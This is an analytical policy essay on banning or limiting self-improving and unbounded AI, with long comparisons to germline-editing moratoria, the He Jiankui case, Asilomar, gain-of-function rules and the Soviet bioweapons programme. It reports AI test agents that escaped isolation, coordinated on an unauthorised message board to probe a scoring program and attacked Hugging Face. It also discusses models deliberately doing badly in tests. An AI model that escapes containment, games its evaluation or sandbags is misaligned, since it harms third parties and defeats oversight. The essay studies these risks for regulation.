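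Hinton and his colleagues also suggest limiting how fast capabilities may grow. A speed limit comes closest to addressing ControlAI's original worry about improvement "at machine speed", and it could apply to a closed loop that a company had disguised by adding reviewers in name only. But it could also apply to a team of people who sped up because they had a very good idea or bought more chips. To limit only AI's contribution, a regulator would need to know how fast the company would have gone without AI. METR needed months of inside access to estimate that.

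A company could evade a limit on how fast models improve by keeping its best model in-house and showing the regulator its improvements in instalments. A model that deliberately did badly in tests would also appear to improve slowly. Even accurate tests measure an improvement only after it has happened, so the regulator would learn that a company had broken the limit only once the more capable model existed.

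The law might instead depend on which model AI is modifying. It could forbid a model to change its own weights, or forbid any AI to change a model above a certain size. A ban on models changing their own weights is easy to evade, because two models could take turns modifying each other. A model could also write a better training program for an engineer to run on a new network. The model would not have changed any weights, even though its program might account for most of the new network's improvement. A size limit would at least allow the many small, harmless cases, such as a hospital using a large model to label letters so that a tiny one can learn to sort them.

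Safety research is a difficult case for all of these tests. Automated alignment research, for example, uses AI to find ways to make AI do what people intend. An agent might send a model thousands of harmful requests, collect the ones that succeed and train the model to refuse them. The agent would do most of the work, quickly, and would change the weights of a frontier model. Under *A Narrow Path*, it would probably count as playing a major role in improving an AI system.

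Exempting safety work would create a large loophole. Reinforcement learning from human feedback grew partly out of safety research, and it helped turn raw language models into products like ChatGPT. A company could do a lot of commercially valuable research under a safety exemption without lying about its purpose.

A narrower exemption could cover work that examines models without training them. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations of what individual units in the much older GPT-2 respond to, without changing any weights. Engineers could later use such findings to build stronger models, but people would still have to take that step. The exemption would not cover an agent that trains models to refuse harmful requests, so the ban would still block some safety work.

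Human sign-off is probably the most workable of the four if the law requires it for large training runs instead of for every change. A company might start twenty such runs a year, so a reviewer could spend weeks on each, and the necessary computers are hard to hide. But researchers often find better algorithms in small experiments. Agents could run thousands of these below the size limit and show the reviewer only the finished training method. Requiring companies to report how much computing their agents use without a person's approval would help, but an inspector would need to be able to check the records.

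Congress may start by measuring AI self-improvement. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Pat Harrigan co-leads, would track it and let NIST, the federal standards agency, follow these capabilities as they develop, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The bill would not ban anything, but it could supply the independent figures that a share or speed limit would need, in place of those companies now publish about themselves.

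### What makes an agent bounded?

*A Narrow Path* would ban unbounded AI, which it defines in effect as any AI whose developer can't supply a valid safety justification, rather than by a list of dangerous activities. Whether a model counts as bounded therefore depends partly on what people know about it. A model could go from banned to permitted because somebody published a better analysis of it, without any change to its weights.

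*Bounded AI might be viable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes in more detail what a bound could be. It starts from Adam Shimi's description of the alignment problem, in which the danger comes from systems whose impact is of unknown size and which nobody can interrupt. The post proposes limiting many dimensions of a system's ability at once, so that it is good enough at the things people want from it but too weak at the things that would be dangerous in combination. The limits should hold even if the system is scheming against its owners.

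An agent that designs proteins could plausibly be excellent at biochemistry but hopeless at persuasion and at breaking into computers, as its owners want, because those skills are different enough. Separating the skills is harder for an agent that maintains a company's software, because the knowledge it uses to repair a security hole also helps it to exploit one. The more general the system, the more often a wanted ability is also a dangerous one.

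A proof that a system is bounded would have to show that it never produces a forbidden outcome, for any input and in any environment it could encounter. This requires a precise definition of the forbidden outcomes, which is already difficult for "manipulating a person". It also requires a description of the environments, which for a system with internet access include other people's computers and the people who use them.

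Testing can't guarantee that an agent will never break out, because a prompt of 1,000 word-pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ forms, far too many to try. Testing a sample gives a much weaker guarantee. If 10,000 test runs produce no break-outs, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.03%. A popular agent that runs a million times a day could still break out up to 300 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both, which Cohen and colleagues doubt.

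Researchers can sometimes prove that a neural network has a certain property without trying every input. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues did this for networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network was small, with 300 processing units and five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft. The properties were easy to state, for example that the network should not advise a turn when the other aircraft is far away. A general-purpose model is far larger, and nobody can write "will not harm anyone" as a condition on its outputs.

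On a strict reading, no current general-purpose model with tools and internet access could meet the standard. Legislators who want to keep such models legal would have to accept an argument that falls well short of proof.

The standard could also apply to the product instead of the model. Suppose a company uses a frontier model to answer customers, but the surrounding software lets it send only one of 40 approved replies. If that software is secure, the company could make a convincing case that the product is bounded, however capable the model is. The same model would be unbounded again if someone connected it to a command line. A product rule would allow many ordinary uses of AI that a model rule would forbid, but it would not cover agents that a developer runs inside its own company.

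### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-known break-out so far happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was internally testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) reports that they got out and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents had also reached four other public services.

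Axios reported that the agents were looking for answers to their assignment, while METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked. Neither describes a bid for power, but the agents did coordinate against their instructions on a large scale and attack a company that had no part in the test.

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) says the attack took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. That was nine days after the attack began, but Sanders's Senate office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The office may be counting from when the agents first got out. Either way, the attack ended a week before anyone knew whom to order to stop it.

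HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reports that the American bill's list of forbidden traits includes evading shutdown and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. The ban covers a system that "displays" a trait, and the clearest evidence that the agents would launch such a cyberattack is the attack itself. The proposed department could have ordered OpenAI to disconnect the system, but it could hardly have done so before 20 July.

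The bill's temporary pause might have worked sooner. While in force, it would bar companies from training or modifying covered systems and from deploying unreleased ones, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. If the agents ran on an unreleased model above the compute threshold, and if a court treated an internal test as deployment, the pause would have forbidden the evaluation whether or not anyone suspected that the agents could escape.

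The rule in *A Narrow Path* against AI that is able to break out would have applied before the attack, since the agents presumably had that ability on 10 July. A prosecutor would still have needed evidence of it. OpenAI must have suspected that the agents might be good at hacking, or it would have had little reason to test them, but that suspicion would not have proved that they could defeat a particular barrier.

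The plan's requirement for a safety justification would shift the burden of proof to developers. If OpenAI had needed to show, before running the agents, that they could not escape, it would have failed, and the break-in would not have happened. The evaluation, which was a way of finding out what the agents could do, would not have happened either. A regulator could preserve such tests by allowing them only on computers with no physical connection to any network. The tests would be somewhat less realistic, and agents might still escape through the people operating the computers, but these drawbacks are much smaller than losing the tests.

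A law would also have to specify what a system must break out *of*. MeriTalk describes a case in which a testing mistake at Meta gave a model internet access, which the model used to hack another company. Its owners didn't want this, but the model hardly broke out of anything, since it already had internet access. Without a standard enclosure, a mediocre agent in a badly built one could be illegal while a much more capable agent in a good one remained legal. Regulators could publish a reference enclosure and ban any system that escapes from it in a test. The ban would then apply before a real incident, at least for systems that use their full capabilities in the test.

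The test would also have to use as many agents as the company plans to run. Suppose each agent has a 0.2% chance of finding a hole in the enclosure. A test with one agent would reveal the hole about once in 500 attempts. With 1,200 agents searching independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.998¹²⁰⁰, or about 91%. If the agents share a message board, the one that finds the hole can tell the others.

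## What do the moratoria on human germline editing show?

No government has enforced a ban on self-improving or unbounded AI, so evidence about how one might work has to come from other fields. The 2023 pause letter cited human germline modification as a precedent for restraint. As with the AI proposals, scientists called for a halt until certain conditions were met. Dozens of countries prohibited the practice, but one researcher went ahead anyway.

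Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm cell. The resulting person carries the change and can pass it on to children. Somatic editing, which doctors already use, changes cells in a patient's body that play no part in reproduction. According to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*, American regulators approved Casgevy, a sickle cell treatment and the first therapy to use CRISPR, in 2023. CRISPR is a molecular tool that, in its classic form, cuts DNA at a chosen place. The gene changes when the cell repairs the cut. The harm from a faulty somatic edit will very probably end with the patient, while a mistake in an embryo could pass to later generations.

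An edited embryo in a laboratory dish can pass on its changes only if a clinician transfers it to a womb, and most of the law on germline editing is about that step.

### A treaty, a summit and a count of laws

Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty on human rights and medicine, allows changes to a human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* counts 29 European signatories. Britain, China and the United States are not among them. Researchers did not turn CRISPR into a gene-editing tool until 2012, so the signatories gave up something nobody could yet do well, while AI companies would have to give up work that already brings in customers.

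In December 2015 the American, Chinese and British science academies held a summit on the new technique in Washington. The organisers agreed unanimously that it would be "irresponsible" to create genetically modified children without knowing it was safe, according to MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR experts are calling for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). They also wanted broad societal consensus on any proposed use. The 2025 statement on superintelligence sets two very similar conditions, and neither group of drafters said who would decide whether its conditions had been met.

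In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020) looked for national rules in 106 countries. They read 126 laws, regulations, guidelines, codes and treaties, and classified each country by their wording. Ten countries had nothing relevant, so the table covers the other 96.

| Position | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Editing embryos in the laboratory only |
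|---|---|---|
| Prohibited outright | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibited with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Explicitly permitted | 0 | 11 |
| Unclear | 3 | 6 |
| No policy on the point | 18 | 56 |

Of the 78 countries with a policy on pregnancies from edited embryos, 75 (96%) prohibit them. But those 78 are only about 40% of the world's countries. The rest had no rule on such pregnancies or were outside the survey, so a clinic that wanted to offer them would still have many countries to try.

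The 75 prohibitions also differ greatly in strength. A Canadian statute forbids altering an embryo's genome in a way that descendants could inherit. The survey counts Benin because its law forbids every method of assisted reproduction that it does not list. China, India, Ireland and Japan relied on guidelines, which are harder to enforce than laws, as *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* points out. Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) told a critic in *Response to Levrier re* that they had not tried to examine each policy in its national context. Two of the survey's four authors work for the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group that is wary of heritable editing, though they published the legal passages so that others could check their judgements.

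The United States counts as prohibiting germline editing because of a clause that Congress has attached to the budget every year since 2015. A company that wants to test a new drug in people must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and may normally begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency objects. The clause, which Baylis and colleagues reproduce in their supplementary tables, bars the FDA from spending money to acknowledge any application that involves an embryo with a heritable genetic change. Such an application is treated as never received, so the 30-day period does not begin.

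This provision works without defining a dangerous edit or testing for safety, but it lapses if Congress leaves it out of one budget. In Stanford Law School's *The First Gene-edited Babies*, the law professor Hank Greely expects that anyone who tried the procedure illegally would face federal criminal charges, but he notes that a court might first have to decide whether an edited embryo is a drug or biological product.

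### The trial in Shenzhen

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, knew what his colleagues thought of creating gene-edited people. *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019) reports that at a small meeting in California in January 2017, he himself called it "extremely irresponsible" until researchers had solved the safety problems. Five weeks later, he applied for ethical approval to do it.

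He Jiankui planned to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect cells, and recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV. The children were in no danger of catching it from their fathers at conception, because clinics can wash the virus out of sperm. The edit was meant to protect them from infection later in life, which can be prevented in many other ways. The application carried seven signatures from a hospital ethics committee. The hospital later said that the committee had never met about the trial and that somebody had probably forged the signatures.

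The first couples consented in June 2017. By April 2018 one woman was pregnant, and in October she gave birth to twin girls. According to He Jiankui's own data, one twin did not have the edit in both copies of the gene and so would not be protected from HIV. That twin was exposed to the procedure's risks for almost no benefit.

Ryan Ferrell, a public relations specialist whom He Jiankui hired, later listed about 60 people outside the study who had known about or suspected the experiment. One was Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He Jiankui's sequencing company. When Mello heard about the pregnancy, he wrote that the experiment put the child's health at risk and that he would "rather not be kept in the loop". *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies* (Choi and Marchione, 2019) reports that Mello nevertheless remained an adviser. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford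 doctor, spent more than half an hour telling He Jiankui why the plan was wrong and assumed that he had talked him out of it, but the trial was already well under way.

He Jiankui intended to announce the births himself, alongside a scientific paper. But on 8 November 2018 he registered the trial on an official Chinese website, where a reporter found it. MIT Technology Review's *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018) appeared on 25 November, just before a second international summit on genome editing opened in Hong Kong. He Jiankui spoke there on 28 November and revealed that another woman was pregnant. The Chinese government ordered his team to stop work the next day.

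On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues from medical institutes were also sentenced, one to two years in prison and the other to a suspended 18 months, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). The crime was illegal medical practice, because none of the three was qualified to work as a doctor. China's rules against implanting edited embryos had no criminal penalty until an amendment to the criminal law took effect in 2021, so prosecutors would have needed a different charge if He had held a medical licence.

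### Did the norm fail or hold?

The moratoria failed to prevent human germline editing. Rules and international statements were in place, and He Jiankui ignored them for almost two years. David Baltimore, who co-chaired the Hong Kong summit, blamed a failure of self-regulation and a lack of transparency. Greely (2019) fairly called the affair a fiasco that violated "a strong global consensus", but a consensus alone does not ensure that anyone inspects clinics.

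The silence of the 60 people who knew is more worrying than the decision of one ambitious scientist. If each had independently had a 5% chance of alerting the authorities, the chance that at least one would do so would have been about 95% (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Apparently nobody did. Some thought it was none of their business, some thought they had dissuaded him, and an American who disapproved of a Chinese trial had no obvious office to call. Schaefer, Labude and colleagues argue for creating one in *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* (2020). The same problem could easily arise at an AI company, where an engineer who complained to a manager might feel that she had done her duty. The anonymous reporting channels in ControlAI's draft bill address this directly, and they may be more useful than some of its penalties.

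The norm worked much better as a sanction. More than 100 Chinese scientists signed a declaration calling the experiment "crazy", and He Jiankui lost his post and the leadership of his company before he went to prison. The reaction probably also stopped a planned business. In 2017 he had asked a consultant to find investors for "genetic medical tourism" in China or Thailand, and in 2018 he discussed opening a clinic with John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York. Zhang ruled out any further collaboration after the scandal.

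No other team has announced the birth of a gene-edited child in the eight years since. This is decent evidence that the norm deters people who want recognition, as He Jiankui did. It is weaker evidence that the norm deters people who mainly want to sell a service, because they would learn from his case to keep quiet.

### The argument over the word "moratorium"

By the time of the Hong Kong summit, some scientific leaders had moved away from the conditions set in 2015. A committee of the American national academies concluded in 2017 that trials of germline editing "might be permitted" under strict criteria. It wanted continuing public involvement but did not make societal consensus a precondition. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a review of ethics statements from around the world, finds, however, that most opposed heritable editing for the time being.

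The Hong Kong organisers condemned the experiment but declined to call for a ban. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* quotes the closing statement they wrote within days of learning about the twins. They judged trials too risky for now but thought it was "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway toward such trials".

In March 2019 Eric Lander, Emmanuelle Charpentier, Feng Zhang and other scientists and ethicists from seven countries responded in *Nature* with a call for a global moratorium. They suggested that five years "might be appropriate". Laboratory research and somatic treatments would continue. Governments would commit voluntarily, and afterwards each could allow particular uses if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and had broad agreement at home. The proposal was therefore a moratorium in the strict sense,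 with an end date and conditions, but it was weaker than the permanent laws that many countries already had.

The bioethicist Alta Charo, a member of the 2017 committee, doubted that the word "moratorium" would have made any difference. She asked whether anyone could believe that He Jiankui would have stopped because her committee had recommended one. She is probably right about him, since he was already willing to defy his own country's rules. But some people around him thought they were hearing about a premature trial, and they might have reported it sooner if they had thought it was forbidden. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine, goes further and argues that scientific leaders contributed to the affair by failing to draw a clear enough red line. Richard Hynes, another member of the committee, replied that nothing in its report gave He Jiankui permission.

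Some proposed strict criteria instead of a moratorium with a fixed end date. The American version, as Macintosh (2019) summarises it in *Heritable Genome Editing*, would have allowed editing only to avert a serious disease, when there was no reasonable alternative, and under strict oversight. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics in Britain would have required evidence of safety, public debate and regulation by a national authority. Under such criteria, a couple with no other way to have a healthy child could benefit as soon as the technique was ready, without waiting for a moratorium to expire.

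But the committee itself admitted that its criteria were "necessarily vague", so an applicant could claim to meet them when others thought he had not. At a dinner in Hong Kong on the day the news broke, Charo asked He Jiankui whether he understood the principles in the American and British reports. "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria," he said. Nobody else at the table seems to have agreed. Even careful people disagree about such terms. The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024) describes a sharp dispute among scientists and ethicists over what counts as "therapeutic" editing.

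To my mind's eye of a regulator, the trouble was less that the criteria were vague than that He Jiankui applied them to himself.

Vague criteria can still work if an independent regulator applies them and the applicant has to wait for an answer. An AI company that assesses its own model against its own safety policy is in much the same position as He Jiankui at that dinner. This is an argument for a regulator with the power to refuse, which either licensing or a ban would provide.

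### Ten more years, and the start-ups

The five-year moratorium Lander proposed would have ended in March 2024. In May 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium in the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). Bruce Levine, a past president of one of them, said that scientists lacked the tools to make germline editing safe "now and for at least the next 10 years". The organisations also want stronger laws, no academic or financial rewards for unsanctioned work, and limits on access to equipment and materials. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that their call has no legal force.

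Many of their members develop somatic treatments, so they have commercial as well as ethical reasons to support the moratorium. Embryo editing could compete with their products, and a second scandal could damage the whole field's reputation. Their safety concerns are no less sound for that, but an established industry supports the germline moratorium, whereas an AI ban would restrict the richest companies in AI.

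They repeated the call in November 2025, after reports of commercial efforts to make heritable editing acceptable. Undark names Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics as start-ups with an interest in the field. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics.

Origin's scientists test gene editors on stem cells they take from donated embryos, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). This is legal in the United States if no federal money is used. Tie hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to drop the budget clause. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist who chaired He Jiankui's session in Hong Kong, thinks the company is giving people false hope and moving too fast.

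Meanwhile, the technique is improving. In June 2026, researchers led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported that they had edited early embryos by changing single letters of DNA instead of cutting both strands, and detected no damage to the chromosomes. They still called clinical use premature (Hurt, 2026, *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks*).

Charo now worries about "genome-editing tourism", which has a precedent in "three-person IVF", a technique that combines DNA from two women and a man. In 2016 the magazine New Scientist revealed that John Zhang had used it in Mexico because he could not do so legally in the United States. Ten years later, clinics in countries without regulation routinely offer it to foreign patients, according to a STAT investigation that the Center for Genetics and Society summarised in November 2026. Such clinics could start offering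 embryo editing too once enough parents want it.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

The start of a pregnancy is a definite event with a date, a patient and a clinic, so a court can establish that somebody transferred an edited embryo without knowing how the child will turn out. Most definitions of superintelligence lack this advantage because they depend on what a finished system can do. A compute limit like MIRI's comes closer, since a large training run also has a date and a location. But a small training run might well produce a dangerous model, whereas an edit can't be inherited without a pregnancy.

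The bigger difference is that AI research has no natural boundary between an experiment and its effects on the outside world. Scientists can edit an embryo in a dish, learn from it and destroy it without affecting anyone's descendants. *Canada's Assisted Human Reproduction Act* explains that even this is illegal in Canada, although scientists in Britain, Sweden, the United States and China have done it lawfully. By contrast, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. A law that banned only deployment and left research alone would not have covered the attack.

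Research that remains legal can also undermine a ban. Jennifer Doudna, whose laboratory helped turn CRISPR into an editing tool, told Cohen that germline editing became inevitable in 2015, when researchers first used CRISPR on human embryos. That seems too strong, given how little has happened since. But each safer technique weakens the main reason for waiting, just as each more efficient training method makes a compute limit less effective.

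Few people need germline editing, so forgoing it has required little sacrifice so far. A parent with familial adenomatous polyposis, the inherited bowel condition that affects one of Origin's donors, has a 50% chance of passing the mutation to each embryo, but a clinic can test embryos and transfer only those without it. With five embryos, the chance that all of them carry the mutation is 1 in 32. Editing would mainly help couples who produce very few embryos, or who both have two copies of a faulty gene. Any military benefit would also be slow, since an army would have to wait about 18 years for an enhanced recruit. Advanced AI is expected to bring quick commercial and military gains, so restraint over embryo editing is weak evidence that companies and governments would give up advanced AI.

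The start-ups may provide better evidence, since the precedent will be stronger if the prohibitions hold as demand for embryo editing grows. *Global Governance of Human Genome Editing* (2021) predicts that countries, which all agree that heritable editing should not proceed yet, will probably diverge once it is safe and effective. Some opponents would still object if it were proven safe, for reasons such as the concerns about dignity and equality that van Beers (2020), in *Rewriting the human genome, rewriting human rights law?*, finds behind many of the laws. The coalition against superintelligence also includes both people whose objection depends on safety and people who would object regardless, and it too could break up when someone credible announces that the technology is under control.

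The norm could also survive a violation. He Jiankui's experiment exposed three children to unknown risks, but governments had time to punish him and tighten their laws. Advocates of an AI ban fear a mistake that nobody could correct afterwards, so they need a much better record. Scientists first edited human embryos with CRISPR in 2015, and in the eleven years since, one team is publicly known to have started pregnancies with edited embryos. If violations occurred at random at that rate, there would be about 1.8 on average in the 20 years that ControlAI wants, and the chance of none would be about 16%. A rate estimated from a single case is very uncertain, and the true number of violations may be higher.

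Medicine also had institutions that made punishment easier. Fertility clinics need licensed staff, hospitals have ethics committees, and the court in Shenzhen could fall back on the law against practising medicine without qualifications. AI engineers don't need a licence that a regulator could take away, though chip suppliers and data centre operators could help enforce a ban if a law required them to check their customers. Far fewer groups could break an AI ban than a ban on embryo editing, at least until training becomes much cheaper. The biotech entrepreneur Lucas Harrington has estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, while developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions.

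## What do other bans on research show about definitions and cheating?

Embryo editing is a poor guide to how governments cheat on research bans. He Jiankui had a small team and intended to announce his results, while a government that breaks a ban can employ thousands of people and has every reason to hide what they do. Embryo editing is also a poor guide to definitions, because a ban can easily draw the line at the start of a pregnancy. Earlier bans in biology and nuclear physics had to deal with both secret government work and lines that were harder to draw.

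### The moratorium that ended after seven months

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had used it to make *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, resistant to an antibiotic. A year later, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

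The 11 signatories admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Cohen and Boyer were among them, so some of the people best able to do the experiments were giving them up. The request was also easy to follow, because it mostly described which pieces of DNA a biologist would join together, and she could usually tell from her own plans whether an experiment was on the list. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but everyone complied.

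In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to continue a pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. Their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* let most of the work proceed under four levels of containment, which ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to airlocks, filtered air and a shower on the way out. Scientists would still put off work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, work with toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

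The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued detailed guidelines in July 1976. For some experiments, the guidelines required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. A dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre, so spilling a 10-millilitre tube would leave about 100 survivors, while spilling 10 litres would leave about 100,000. That is a good reason to restrict large cultures even when the bacteria are weakened.

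Legislators proposed controls, but none became law. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH could amend its rules as evidence came in.

Asilomar is the most encouraging precedent, but it was an easy test. Scientists gave up a few experiments for seven months, and anyone who cheated would have gained only a short lead over rivals while risking their NIH funding. We don't know whether the agreement would have lasted 20 years or survived the arrival of a product worth billions. The risk-based rules that replaced the moratorium also depended on weakened bacteria, which researchers could test before relying on them. AI developers have no proven equivalent, which would be a highly capable model that stops working outside the lab. And because the moratorium was replaced by such rules, supporters of licensing can cite Asilomar at least as easily as supporters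 of a ban.

### Defining an experiment by what might come out of it

"Gain-of-function" research gives an organism new abilities. The controversial kind makes a virus deadlier or easier to catch, usually to learn which natural changes would be dangerous. In 2011 laboratories in Wisconsin and the Netherlands caused an outcry by trying to make H5N1 bird flu spread easily between ferrets. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accidentally put laboratory staff at risk of anthrax, and it sent a lethal strain of flu to another laboratory that had ordered a harmless one, according to Infowarrior's mailing-list copy of the news report *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted*.

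On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government paused new funding for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The category covered any influenza virus, including mild strains, according to HHS, the federal health department. The pause stopped 21 projects, some of which aimed at better vaccines for seasonal flu, according to Science Trends' *U.S. Has Lifted A 3-Year Long Ban On Creating Deadly Viruses*. Officials later exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS (TheBlaze, 2017). If a regulator has to exempt nearly half of what a rule stopped, the wording was probably too broad, though the exemptions may have been too generous.

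The wording has changed several times since:

| Date | Category | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Work expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or transmissible | No new federal money |
| 2017 | "Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" | Extra review before funding |
| 2024 | "Pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" | Closer oversight, due to begin on 6 May 2025 |
| May 2025 | "Dangerous gain-of-function research": seven outcomes, for any infectious agent or toxin | Suspension of federally funded work |
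| July 2026 | The same seven outcomes, extended to harm to animals and plants | No federal money; outside review for work that might qualify |

The 2024 policy avoided the term "gain of function" because it was somewhat vague, as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2024) noted. President Trump's executive order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), brought the term back the day before that policy was due to take effect and promised a replacement policy within 120 days. In September 2025, Reason (2025) reported that the deadline had passed with nothing published. The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

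In the meantime, funders had suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). One of the seven outcomes is giving a microbe resistance to a useful drug, and a scientist studying how tuberculosis becomes resistant might well do that. Such research could therefore fall under a policy about pandemics, even though tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

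Another outcome is "altering the host range" of an organism. Virologists often adapt a human virus to infect mice so that they can test treatments, which changes the host range even if the virus becomes no more dangerous to people. Such an experiment counts as dangerous only if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences", so the distinction between routine work and work that could start a pandemic depends on that phrase. The policy defines it as an event with a "substantially negative outcome", which is hardly more precise.

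The policy then sorts experiments by probability. Those with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome get no federal money, while those that only have the potential for one go to an outside panel. An experiment counts as having that potential only if experts see a "non-trivial likelihood" of the outcome. The policy doesn't give a number for either phrase. A biologist who thinks there is a 5% chance that her virus will become more transmissible has to guess which category her experiment falls into, and if she guesses wrong, she could lose federal funding for up to five years. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, says the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

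Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, makes a case for broad wording, arguing that no number of lists could cover everything the life sciences will produce. The 2014 list named three kinds of virus, so a scientist could have made a different one more contagious without violating the pause. A broad description is harder to evade than a short list, but also harder to obey. Drafters of the AI bills face the same choice between a compute limit and a definition based on harm. The American experience with virus research suggests that a government can try both approaches within twelve years and still leave almost everyone dissatisfied.

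Scientists can also cheat fairly easily, because they declare in writing whether their own proposals fall under the policy, and the outside panel may audit no more than 25% of the negative declarations each year. Someone who files one false declaration therefore has at least a 75% chance of escaping the random audit, and someone who files four has at least about a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of escaping it all four times. The prohibition doesn't cover private laboratories that receive no federal money, and according to the policy, stopping them would take a new law.

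### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The definition depends on purpose because a factory can use the same tanks to grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb. The treaty has no inspectors to check which purpose a factory serves. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

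The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme. In 1973 it created Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that served as cover, according to The Guardian (2001). Vladimir Pasechnik ran one of its institutes, which officially worked on vaccines and crop protection, but his actual job was to develop ways to produce weapons. Estimates of the network's size vary, but the Federation of American Scientists cites one of at least 47 laboratories and test sites with more than 40,000 workers, 9,000 of them scientists.

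Foreign governments got one strong hint in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and without access to the site nobody abroad could disprove that. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992.

Pasechnik, the first insider to reveal the programme, defected to Britain during a visit to Paris in 1989. He described an effort ten times as large as British or American intelligence had estimated. Kanatjan Alibekov, who later called himself Ken Alibek, defected in 1992. Chas (2022) notes that the programme's full extent, including the mass production of smallpox as a weapon, emerged only after these two men talked.

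From 1975 to 1989, a workforce of 40,000 would have put in 560,000 person-years before anyone defected and revealed the project. This suggests that a large secret project may not leak quickly, though many of the workers probably didn't know the real purpose, and most could not leave the country. An engineer at an AI company in California can resign and call a journalist, but one at a secret government laboratory might be in much the same position as Pasechnik's staff.

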